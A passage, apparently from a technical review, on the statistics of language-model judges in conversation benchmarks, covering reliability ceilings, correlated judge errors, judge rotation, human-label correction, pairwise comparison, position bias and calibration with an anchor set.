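Estimates of how many items an evaluation needs are unstable when the target is close to the ceiling. With MT-Bench's own rubric, the ceiling was 0.804 before Anand matched the two sets of data, and one judge needed 860 items to reach 0.8. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so one judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of items.

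Like any reliability coefficient, the ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. Anand counts each model's three prompt configurations as separate systems. Comparing models regardless of prompt lowers MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges from 0.600 to 0.404.

### Are judges a random sample?

Dividing $\sigma_{sj}^2$ by the number of judges assumes that the judges are a random sample from a larger set. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives the usual justification, that the raters represent a larger universe of possible raters and the findings should hold beyond the raters in the study. That is plausible for exam markers, who come from a large pool of similarly trained people. But evaluators pick language-model judges from a short list of models, most of them made by a few companies.

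Kishore advises treating judge models as random when the conclusion concerns competent language models in general, and as fixed when it concerns a specific set. If a benchmark defines its score as the one a particular judge gives, that judge's preferences are part of what the benchmark measures. The system-by-judge variance then moves from the error to the signal:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2 + \left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2\right)/n_i}$$

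If the judge is treated as fixed, MT-Bench with 80 questions and one run has a reliability of 0.90. If the judge is treated as one draw from a larger set of judges, the same data give a reliability of 0.54. Adding questions moves the fixed-judge reliability toward 1, without the lower limit that applies when the judge is a draw from a larger set.

Judges still disagree, but their disagreement is now a question of validity. A reliability score of 0.90 means that new questions would produce nearly the same ranking with this judge. Repeating the measurement cannot show whether the qualities this judge rewards make a conversation good.

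Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether the ranking would hold with another sensible choice of judge. Treating the judges as a random sample is a useful approximation for answering this, even though nobody drew them at random. How far the answer generalizes depends on which judges were used, so readers can learn little from a reliability figure without a list of them.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

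The system-by-judge variance measures only disagreement between judges, so it stays small if every judge overrates long replies. Such a shared bias is plausible because reply length explained 13 to 17% of the variance between systems on Anand's three public item sets, although some long replies may have been better.

Suppose each of $k$ judges makes errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. As with scores from separate turns, averaging them divides the error variance not by $k$ but only by

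$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the number of independent judges that the panel is worth, and it can never exceed $1/r$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much nine judges' errors overlapped on 1,000 items with known labels. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were wrong uses of the label "contradiction".

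*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, found a similar result. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still did better than any of its members, so correlated errors reduce the benefit of a panel but don't eliminate it.

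Both studies concern verdicts on single short items. Averaging over many conversations tends to cancel mistakes about particular conversations, even those all the judges make, but it does not cancel a shared preference for one target model's style.

The formula can mislead anyone choosing a panel. Anand had five open models judge the same material and found that they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. A panel from one family will therefore have a smaller system-by-judge variance and a higher ceiling. It will look more reliable because its members share preferences that the formula doesn't include in the error.

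Anand also compared judges with human experts on SummEval, a set of article summaries. Increasing the design from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability, which measures how consistently the judges reproduce their own ranking, from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking and that of three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and the last few increases in design size did not raise it further.

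### Extra votes from the same model

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes from one judge. The judges were four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax models. The main test was LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of single answers. At a temperature of 0.7, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax.

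The next table puts these correlations into the formula, alongside the ones from *SynthAVE*. It uses 0.95 for repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge.

| Number of votes | Different families ($r$ = 0.34) | Same family ($r$ = 0.53) | Same Qwen3 model ($r$ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

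The correlations come from different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate. But it suggests that two judges from different families can be more useful than any number of votes from one consistent judge.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The example is odd because the judge was wrong more often than right, so three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%. The stronger evidence is that a formula using the measured correlation predicted the accuracy of every single-model jury to within two percentage points. The formula for independent votes typically missed by eight points on LLMBar and nine on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs.

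Replacing the judge with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy to 61.7%, a much larger gain than extra votes produced. But no judge was best on every dataset, and moving from one MiniMax version to the next never made a reliable difference. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

A high error correlation largely means that the judge is consistent. A judge that nearly always repeats its verdict also repeats its mistakes. The judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment were less consistent, and a vote of three raised accuracy by one to three percentage points.

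Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% accuracy when paired with GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The software also counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and nobody recorded how often that happened, so the apparent gains from debate are hard to interpret.

### Rotating judges across conversations

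A panel can use the same number of judge calls as a single judge. Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge method gives each conversation to one judge, rotating through the panel. With five judges and 100 conversations, each judge scores 20. If one judge is half a point stricter than the panel average and another is half a point more lenient, their effects on the final average cancel.

Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as a fixed panel and take its average score as the target. If $k$ judges from a panel of $M$ score every conversation, the choice of judges contributes a variance of

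$$\frac{(M - k)\,\sigma_\gamma^2}{k\,(M - 1)}$$

where $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance of the judges' average offsets for that target model. The contribution is zero when all five take part. If the five were a random sample from a larger set, a fifth of the variance would remain.

The study compared four ways of allocating the same number of judge calls on MT-Bench. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

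| Use of judge calls | 5 calls per question | 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each conversation | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each conversation | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Calling a single judge ten times as often made no difference, as expected from the ceiling. Extra calls to a single judge also did not help on MindEval's ten-turn sessions. In those sessions, all three methods that used several judges always picked the panel's top model, so rotation had no advantage.

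The comparison counts only judge calls and leaves out the cost of generating conversations, which is high when each has ten turns. Five judges can score the same conversation, but five calls in rotation require five conversations. For GPT-5.2 on MindEval, the variances imply that one conversation with five judges leaves a variance of 0.088 per scenario, and five conversations with one judge each leave 0.051. If a conversation costs 4.6 times as much as a judgment, as the token counts for SimpleAudit suggest, the five-conversation design costs almost three times as much. Spending that money on more conversations with five judges each would reduce the variance to 0.030. Rotation is most attractive when the conversations already exist and the budget allows one judgment for each.

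The conversations also need to be shuffled before two judges take turns scoring them. ImpactBench has a teenage and an adult version of every scenario. If the two versions alternated in the list, one judge would score all the teenage versions and the other all the adult versions, and a difference between the judges would look like a difference between teenagers and adults.

Rotating judges cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares, because rotation estimates the panel's average score. A judge's strictness can also vary between benchmarks, so an evaluator can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench and one of the strictest on MindEval.

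### Evidence from longer conversations

Two studies from 2026 had several judges score conversations much longer than MT-Bench's. In both, the judges ranked the target models almost identically, but in one they disagreed on many of the other conclusions.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese tasks with 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions a cat early in the conversation and asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later, and the assistant must leave out lilies because they are poisonous to cats. For most tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each checked the final reply against a list of specific yes-or-no requirements and could refer to the conversation.

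Pairs of judges agreed on an average of 94.1% of the 77,481 requirements. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more raters, was 0.835. The rank correlation between any two judges' rankings of the models was at least 0.98, and all three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first. Qwen 3.6 was the most lenient judge, giving an average score of 63.8%, compared with 59.0% from GPT-5.2 and 60.1% from DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

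The published scores imply a system-by-judge variance of about 0.87 squared percentage points and a between-system variance of about 121, which gives a single-judge ceiling of 0.99. The ceiling is this high partly because the models' scores range from 39 to 77%, and partly because ordinary software grades one of the six task types. For the top seven models alone, the ceiling is 0.86.

Close comparisons can still depend on the judge. The choice of judge alone gives a minimum detectable difference of about 2.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.8 points above Claude Opus 4.7 with Qwen 3.6 as the judge, but 1.2 points below it with GPT-5.2.

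*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) studied whether assistants encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A simulated user talked to each of eight models for up to 12 turns. In some conversations the user increasingly treated the assistant as a person, expressed affection or relied on it for decisions, and in control conversations the user did none of these. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored every reply on seven behaviours, from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages attachment).

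The two judges' rankings of the eight models correlated at 0.98. Singh and colleagues then made 24 comparisons to test whether each kind of pressure raised the relevant score above the control level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Significant increases under pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
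| Highest model average divided by the lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 reached different verdicts on 10 of the 24 comparisons, and in seven the effects had opposite signs. GPT-5.2 mainly raised the low scores, whereas adding the same amount to every score would have cancelled out in each comparison with the control conversations. For example, when an assistant moves from keeping a boundary to giving a neutral reply, Claude Sonnet 4 raises its score from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.2 may give a 1 both times. The effect then disappears from GPT-5.2's scores, especially for models that rarely encouraged attachment.

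Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which was high because the eight models were far apart. Among conversations with the same target model, the correlation averaged only 0.47, and the comparisons with control conversations depend on that agreement. A second judge should repeat the actual test behind a claim, because agreement on a leaderboard does not show that two judges agree about what changes a model's behaviour.

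Singh and colleagues had no human ratings, so their data can't show which judge is more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 was both a judge and the simulated user, so the user's messages and the judge's scores may reflect similar criteria for escalation. The rubrics probably explain part of the contrast with *Hy-MultiTurn*, since deciding whether a reply recommends lilies takes less interpretation than deciding whether it is neutral.

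### What human labels can correct

Human labels on a sample of conversations can reveal an error that all the judges share. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse a method called prediction-powered inference. A judge scores $N$ conversations, and people and the judge both score another $n$. If $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ the human one, the corrected score is

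$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 2,000 conversations. On another 100 conversations, the judge passes 72% and people pass 64%. The judge is eight percentage points too lenient, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 62%.

The correction removes the bias on average, but its own precision depends on the number of human labels. With the best weighting of the two kinds of data, the judge's verdicts make each human label worth at most

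$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts on that model's conversations. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133, and one of 0.9 makes them worth up to 526.

Dorner and colleagues prove that adding judge verdicts to human labels can at most double the effective number of human labels when the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model. In that case, 100 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 200 human labels would. The proof covers yes-or-no scores and a judge that is right at least half the time. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

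When nearly every conversation is good, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still be poor at finding the bad ones. A high agreement rate therefore does not guarantee that the judge will save much human labeling. Suppose a model does well in 90 of 100 conversations. A judge passes 82 of the good ones and fails three of the ten bad ones, so it is right 85% of the time. However, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is only 0.20, and adding the verdicts makes 100 human labels about as informative as 104.

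Dorner and colleagues checked the limit with expert votes on MT-Bench answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the possible gain came close to two for some of the six models but never exceeded it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The limit may be less restrictive for some conversation benchmarks, because checking a reply can be easier than writing it. A judge that only has to notice that the assistant forgot an allergy may make far fewer mistakes than the assistant. An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from the human-labelled sample to check how much human labelling the judge saves.

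Each target model needs its own human labels, because a judge may be lenient towards one model and strict towards another. Applying the same average correction to all ten models would leave that difference in the ranking. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a regression that jointly estimates the models' quality and the effect of using a human or an automated grader. A single grader effect captures only general strictness, so detecting favouritism also requires a term for each combination of grader and target model.

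Human raters also disagree about which systems are better. On SummEval, the system-by-rater variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for Anand's language-model judges. These figures cover only one quality in one older summarisation task, but they suggest that one person's labels are a weak standard for correcting a judge, and that several people should rate the labelled sample.

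## Comparing two conversations instead of scoring each one

A judge's strictness can change from one call to the next, so one assistant can gain an unearned advantage over another if the judge happens to score its conversation more leniently. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads both conversations in the same call, so a strict reading should count against both. But the evaluator usually learns only which conversation won, and the winner can depend on which came first in the prompt.

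### How a shared error cancels

Suppose the error in each conversation's score has a variance of $V$, and the two errors have a correlation of $r$. The error in the gap between the scores then has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = V + V - 2rV = 2V(1-r)$$

If the judge scores the conversations in separate calls, the errors are unrelated and $r$ is 0. If it reads them together and unusual strictness lowers both scores, $r$ is positive and part of the error cancels. The table uses the noise from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where $V$ was 0.36, and assumes normally distributed errors.

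| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of the gap | Wrong winner, true gap of 0.2 | Wrong winner, true gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 points | 41% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 points | 37% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 points | 30% | 0.4% |

Even when a judge's errors on two conversations are highly correlated, its verdict on a close pair remains uncertain. The correlation is also hard to measure, because a pairwise judge returns one verdict instead of two scores. It could be negative if an excellent conversation makes the one beside it look worse than it would alone. The errors would then move in opposite directions and make the comparison noisier.

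A judge that is always strict doesn't bias the comparison between models in either format, because its strictness affects both equally. Pairwise comparison can also cancel strictness that varies between calls. It does not cancel a judge's preference for one model's style or remove the random variation in how each conversation went.

### What a verdict leaves out

Suppose assistant A scores 1 point higher than assistant B in six out of ten conversations and 4 points lower in the other four. A has a win rate of 60%, but its average score is 1 point lower than B's. If A gave dangerous advice in those four conversations, choosing the assistant with the higher win rate would be a mistake.

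Recording only the winner of each comparison, and not the size of the gap, also increases the number of conversations a test needs, by about 57% if the gaps are normally distributed and the models are close. To make up for this, pairwise judging would have to lower the variance of the gaps by at least 36%. That is often impossible, because judge noise is only part of the variance. In the invented example with $S$ = 1.0, $C$ = 0.8 and $J$ = 0.36, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' usual scores on the scenarios, the gap on one scenario has a variance of 2.72. Removing all the judge noise would lower this by only 26%, to 2.00.

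This calculation assumes that the scores measure quality well, and Sood argues in *From Scores to Signs* (2026) that they often don't. In one public dataset of 480 answers, GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of them a score of exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger reference judge, GPT-5, spread its scores much more widely. When a judge gives most answers the same score, the gaps between scores contain little information, so little is lost by recording only which answer won. An evaluator can also ask a pairwise judge how much better the winner was, which keeps some information about the size of the gap. Sood accepts that win rates alone are not enough when a decision depends on an absolute standard, such as a safety threshold.

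### From verdicts to a ranking

With two models, the win rate is the result. With more, the evaluator has to combine verdicts from many pairs, and most leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model or the closely related Elo system from chess. The Bradley-Terry model gives each target model a strength $\theta$ and assumes that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}$$

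Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A model that leads by 1 in strength has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three models 100 times, with no ties. Software then searches for the model strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely.

| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
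| A against B | 60 of 100 | 55% |
| B against C | 75 of 100 | 70% |
| A against C | 70 of 100 | 75% |

The fitted strengths are 1.08 for A, 0.86 for B and 0 for C. A beat B directly, but B did better than A against C, so A's fitted lead over B is smaller than its lead in their direct comparisons. Each model's fitted win probabilities add up to its actual number of wins, which is 130 for A, 115 for B and 55 for C. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 converts them to the Elo scale, where A leads B by 37 points and B leads C by 150.

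Only differences between strengths matter, so C's strength of 0 is arbitrary. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) points out that a high Bradley-Terry score does not show that a model is good at a task, because every model in the group may be failing at it. Giving each model a single strength also can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons, the fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

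The model's main practical advantage is that the judge does not have to compare every pair on every question. On two of their five benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt collected only 20 to 30% of the possible comparisons. The error bars still have to account for comparisons that share material. If two models each have four conversations from a scenario, the judge can make 16 comparisons, but they all draw on the same eight conversations. Resampling whole scenarios avoids treating the 16 verdicts as independent.

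### Anand's pairwise experiment

Anand tested whether judges disagree less about which models are better when they compare answers directly. The test used single answers rather than conversations. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems with answers from a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. They judged every pair in both orders and repeated each judgment. With incomplete data removed, the balanced analysis covered 11 systems and 19 items.

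The single-judge ceiling on reliability was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. With nine judges and pointwise scores, the ceilings on Anand's four item sets ranged from 0.600 to 0.792. The single-judge ceiling was high partly because of the systems chosen, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, depending on the order of the answers.

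The advantage over pointwise scoring is less certain than Anand suggests. Anand argues that the lower ends of the pairwise intervals, 0.934 for all systems and 0.824 without the 2023 models, are above every pointwise ceiling in the study. That is true of the nine-judge ceilings, but with six current judges, three of the four pointwise ceilings (0.829, 0.918 and 0.929) were above 0.824. The pairwise format probably reduces disagreement between judges, but choosing better judges achieves much of the same improvement.

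One judge may also miss small gains even when the ceiling is high. With one judge and both orders, the minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points for 30 items, 10.1 for 500 and 9.8 for 805. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, with a median of 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 37 of the 53 (70%) were below the detectable difference for one judge, and 27 (51%) were below it for two.

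Anand attributes this to a small effect measured over a few hundred items, which implies that more items would help. The published variances suggest otherwise. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited items the detectable difference for one judge would be

$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.092$$

or 9.2 percentage points. Almost all of the 9.8 points for 805 items therefore comes from disagreement between judges. The ceiling is high only because the systems' win rates differed by much more than this. A variance estimated from four judges and 11 systems is imprecise, and the other subsets of Anand's data imply limits between 5 and 13 points. But the conclusion for close comparisons is the same as with pointwise scores, since a second judge helps more than additional items. At 500 items, it lowers the detectable difference from 10.1 points to 7.5.

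### Position bias

Pairwise prompts introduce an error that pointwise prompts don't have. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

How much this distorts a result depends on the design. Suppose a new model and the baseline are equally good, but each wins 8.6 percentage points more often when it comes first. The new model then wins 54.3% of comparisons when it comes first and 45.7% when it comes second, so always putting it first overstates its win rate by 4.3 points. Anand compares the full 8.6 points with the median published gain, but the full amount applies only if one system always came first and its rival always came second.

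If two new models are both shown first against the same baseline, the average advantage of being shown first cancels when the models are compared, but differences in that advantage between systems remain. A standard deviation of 7.3 points in the advantage would shift the gap between the two models by about 5 points in either direction, although some of that variation is probably sampling noise.

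*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports a position bias, because "answer A" won the majority vote on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This evidence is weaker because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials and GPT-4o-mini had written every answer labelled A, so the judge may have favored its own answers.

*Reliability without Validity* swapped the order of the answers and showed that judges differ greatly in how much order affects them, but few papers report any precaution. In Anand's audit, only 15.9% of papers with a judged comparison controlled the order, although the sample includes papers with pointwise scores, where order doesn't matter.

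### Judging in both orders

The simplest precaution is to randomise the order for each pair. This needs no extra judge calls and removes the bias from the average, but each verdict still depends partly on position. Judging every pair in both orders removes that dependence too. It doubles the number of judge calls but needs no new conversations, and the second call also averages out some run-to-run noise.

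If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the evaluator needs a rule for pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge picks A in 80% of calls when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second, and the two calls on each pair are independent. A's average win rate is 60%. A wins both calls on 32% of pairs, B wins both on 12%, and the verdicts conflict on 56%.

Counting each conflict as half a win for each side gives A a win rate of 32% + 28% = 60%, the same as the average. Dropping the conflicting pairs gives A 32/44, or 73%, which exaggerates its lead because the close comparisons have been removed. Evaluators who drop pairs should at least report how many they dropped.

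A judge's verdicts on the same pair can disagree even without position bias, because they vary between calls. A judge that picks A in 60% of calls regardless of order would give conflicting verdicts on 48% of pairs. The direction of the conflicts is better evidence of bias. In the biased example, the judge picks, in both orders, whichever conversation comes first on 48% of all pairs and whichever comes second on 8%. Without position bias, the two shares would be equal, at 24% each.

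When the verdict on a particular pair matters, conflicting votes are a reason to collect more, half with the conversations in each order. If the votes remain divided, reporting the pair as undecided is more accurate than reporting a narrow majority.

An evaluator who did not balance the order can partly correct for position bias afterwards by adding a constant for the first position to the Bradley-Terry formula. Remeli and Hardt corrected for other biases in the same way, adding terms for length, headings, bold text, lists and whether the judge came from the same model family as the answer. This works only if the data contain enough variation. If one model always came first, the evaluator can't separate its strength from the advantage of its position.

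### Do verdicts rank the most accurate models highest?

Judges can agree about a winner and still be wrong, so a test of the method needs questions with known answers. Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with such questions, on subjects including school mathematics, graduate-level science and factual recall. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write their answers. Judges then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and Remeli and Hardt used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into a ranking of 10 to 27 models per benchmark.

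With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ranking ordered only 6 to 9% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking on four of the five benchmarks, but 20% on the fifth, a factual benchmark called SimpleQA. Remeli and Hardt had removed some models so that those remaining differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point.

To test whether the pairwise format was responsible for the good results, the researchers also asked each judge to mark single answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each ranking and the accuracy ranking.

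| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Marking single answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pairwise comparison and direct scoring did about equally well on average, but pairwise comparison took two to five times as many judge calls. It clearly helped when the judge was weak. GPT-OSS-20B, which could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself, put 21 of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order with direct scoring and 11 with pairwise comparison. Remeli and Hardt found the same pattern for three of the four weak judges they examined. The fourth, Gemma 3 27B, did better with direct scoring.

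A judge that cannot determine the correct answer can still identify which reply looks more careful. This helps rank models by accuracy only if careful-looking replies tend to come from more accurate models. In 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them based on correctness. Rankings from those pairs alone still correlated with accuracy (tau = 0.68).

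Remeli and Hardt traced part of this signal to a fault they call echo, in which a model repeats itself after giving its final answer. In a set of 500 pairs, the judge o3 preferred the first answer 65% of the time when both answers were right or both were wrong. Adding repetition to the first answer lowered that rate to 29%, and adding it to the second raised the rate to 81%. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect.

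Less accurate models repeated themselves more often, so penalizing repetition helped the judge rank them correctly. This would not help with models that rarely repeat themselves, so the judge's agreement with accuracy may be weaker among current chat assistants. The experiment also does not cover conversations or questions without a correct answer.

### When a judge picks a winner between nearly equal scores

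Yagubyan noticed that judges often picked a consistent winner between answers they had scored almost equally. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet on half of the questions, at least 94% of pairwise trials gave the same verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* calls this a paradox and concludes that a forced choice amplifies differences in quality that do not exist.

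The scores do not support so strong a conclusion. Yagubyan tested whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions, and found no significant difference. But that test could miss differences on individual questions if one model was better on half of them and worse on the rest. On a single question, each mean comes from 50 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the gap between two means has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 points is three standard errors. The averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 also left little room for a better answer to score higher.

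Stable verdicts could mean that the comparison reveals a real difference that the scores are too coarse to show. They could also mean that the judge consistently favours something irrelevant, such as a layout that stands out only beside another answer.

If the errors in two scores were independent, a true gap of 0.19 points would make the better answer win about 59% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini matched its own majority in 87% of trials. By the cancellation formula, correlated errors alone could explain this difference only if their correlation were about 0.96, or 0.85 in the same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are rough because the gaps and flip rates varied widely between questions, but correlations that high would mean that nearly all the noise in a score comes from shifts in the judge's strictness.

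The experiments by Wang and colleagues give the first explanation some support, because GPT-4o's token probabilities usually favored the right answer even when its most likely scores were tied. Sood's data are less helpful here because Sood calculated the comparisons from separate scores and never asked the judge to compare two answers directly. When GPT-4.1 nano gave two answers different scores, the higher score matched GPT-5's preference 73.6% of the time. When the scores were equal, the result was close to chance, as the method would produce, since equal scores do not predict a winner.

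A smaller part of the data compares answers to the same prompt. The judge gave the two answers different scores in 26 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on the winner in 22 of them. However, 18 of the 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful system, and the judge agreed with GPT-5 on all 18. It agreed on four of the other eight.

A direct test of whether the judge detects finer differences by comparing conversations would use pairs with nearly the same average score after many pointwise judgments. The judge would compare each pair repeatedly in both orders, and people who had not seen its verdicts would vote on the same pairs. Stable verdicts that matched the human votes well above half the time would indicate that it does, while a match rate near half would indicate that stability makes the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

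Two controls would make the test stricter. The judge should declare a tie between two copies of the same answer, or at least pick each copy equally often across both orders. It should also give a win rate close to 50% when two sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings. A model's answers to one prompt differ in quality, so the judge could still prefer one to another, and only the average over many prompts is informative.

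### Comparing long dialogues

A pairwise prompt for long conversations contains two complete transcripts. The judge has to keep track of both, and the first may be tens of thousands of words back by the time the judge gives a verdict.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. The conversations lasted at least 25 minutes and averaged 34. Afterwards, the participants answered survey questions about how the conversation had gone, and their answers were used to give each conversation a success score.

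Four open models judged the recordings or transcripts. An easy test paired each of 91 very successful conversations with each of 35 unsuccessful ones, for 3,185 pairs. A general test used 1,000 pairs with a smaller minimum gap. In the pointwise format, the models scored each conversation separately, and the researchers counted how often the better one had the higher score. In the pairwise format, the models saw each pair in both orders.

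| Judge and input | General test: scores | General test: comparison | Easy test: scores | Easy test: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 62.1% | 59.3% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

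Comparing two conversations has no clear advantage over scoring each one. It helped Qwen3-Omni-30B with transcripts but hurt it with audio, where the software compared short sections and chose the conversation that won more of them. It made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 picked the first conversation around 90% of the time. When each pair appears in both orders, a judge with that bias can be right at most about 60% of the time, so their low accuracy is weak evidence of whether they understood the conversations.

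Always choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time in the general test and 83.2% in the easy one. In the general test, the best result from scoring transcripts separately was 66.4%. When judges compared the two transcripts directly in that test, only Qwen3.5-27B beat the longer-transcript rule.

The judges are small by current standards, and a stronger model might handle two long transcripts better. The conversations in each pair also came from different people talking about different things, whereas an evaluation of assistants would normally compare conversations from the same scenario, which have more in common. The study is therefore a reason to be careful with long pairwise prompts, but it doesn't show that they are unreliable in general.

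### Calibrating scores with an anchor set

Züfle and colleagues propose keeping pointwise scores and putting different judges on a common scale. Every new judge first scores the same 32 conversations, called an anchor set, for which human scores exist. If the judge's scores on this set have a mean of $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, and the human scores have $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$, the calibrated version of a score $c$ is

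$$t(c) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\,(c - \mu_m)$$

The human scores on the anchor set have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a judge scores the same set on a 10-point scale, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 7.5 is one standard deviation above the judge's mean, so it becomes 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88, on the human scale.

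The researchers then applied the calibration to 200 phone calls about flight bookings, in which people spoke to one of four AI systems or to a human agent. They measured the gap between the judges' score distributions, which is roughly the average distance one judge's scores would have to move to match another's. For overall success, calibration reduced this gap from 1.44 to 0.29, even though the anchor set contained no conversations with AI systems.

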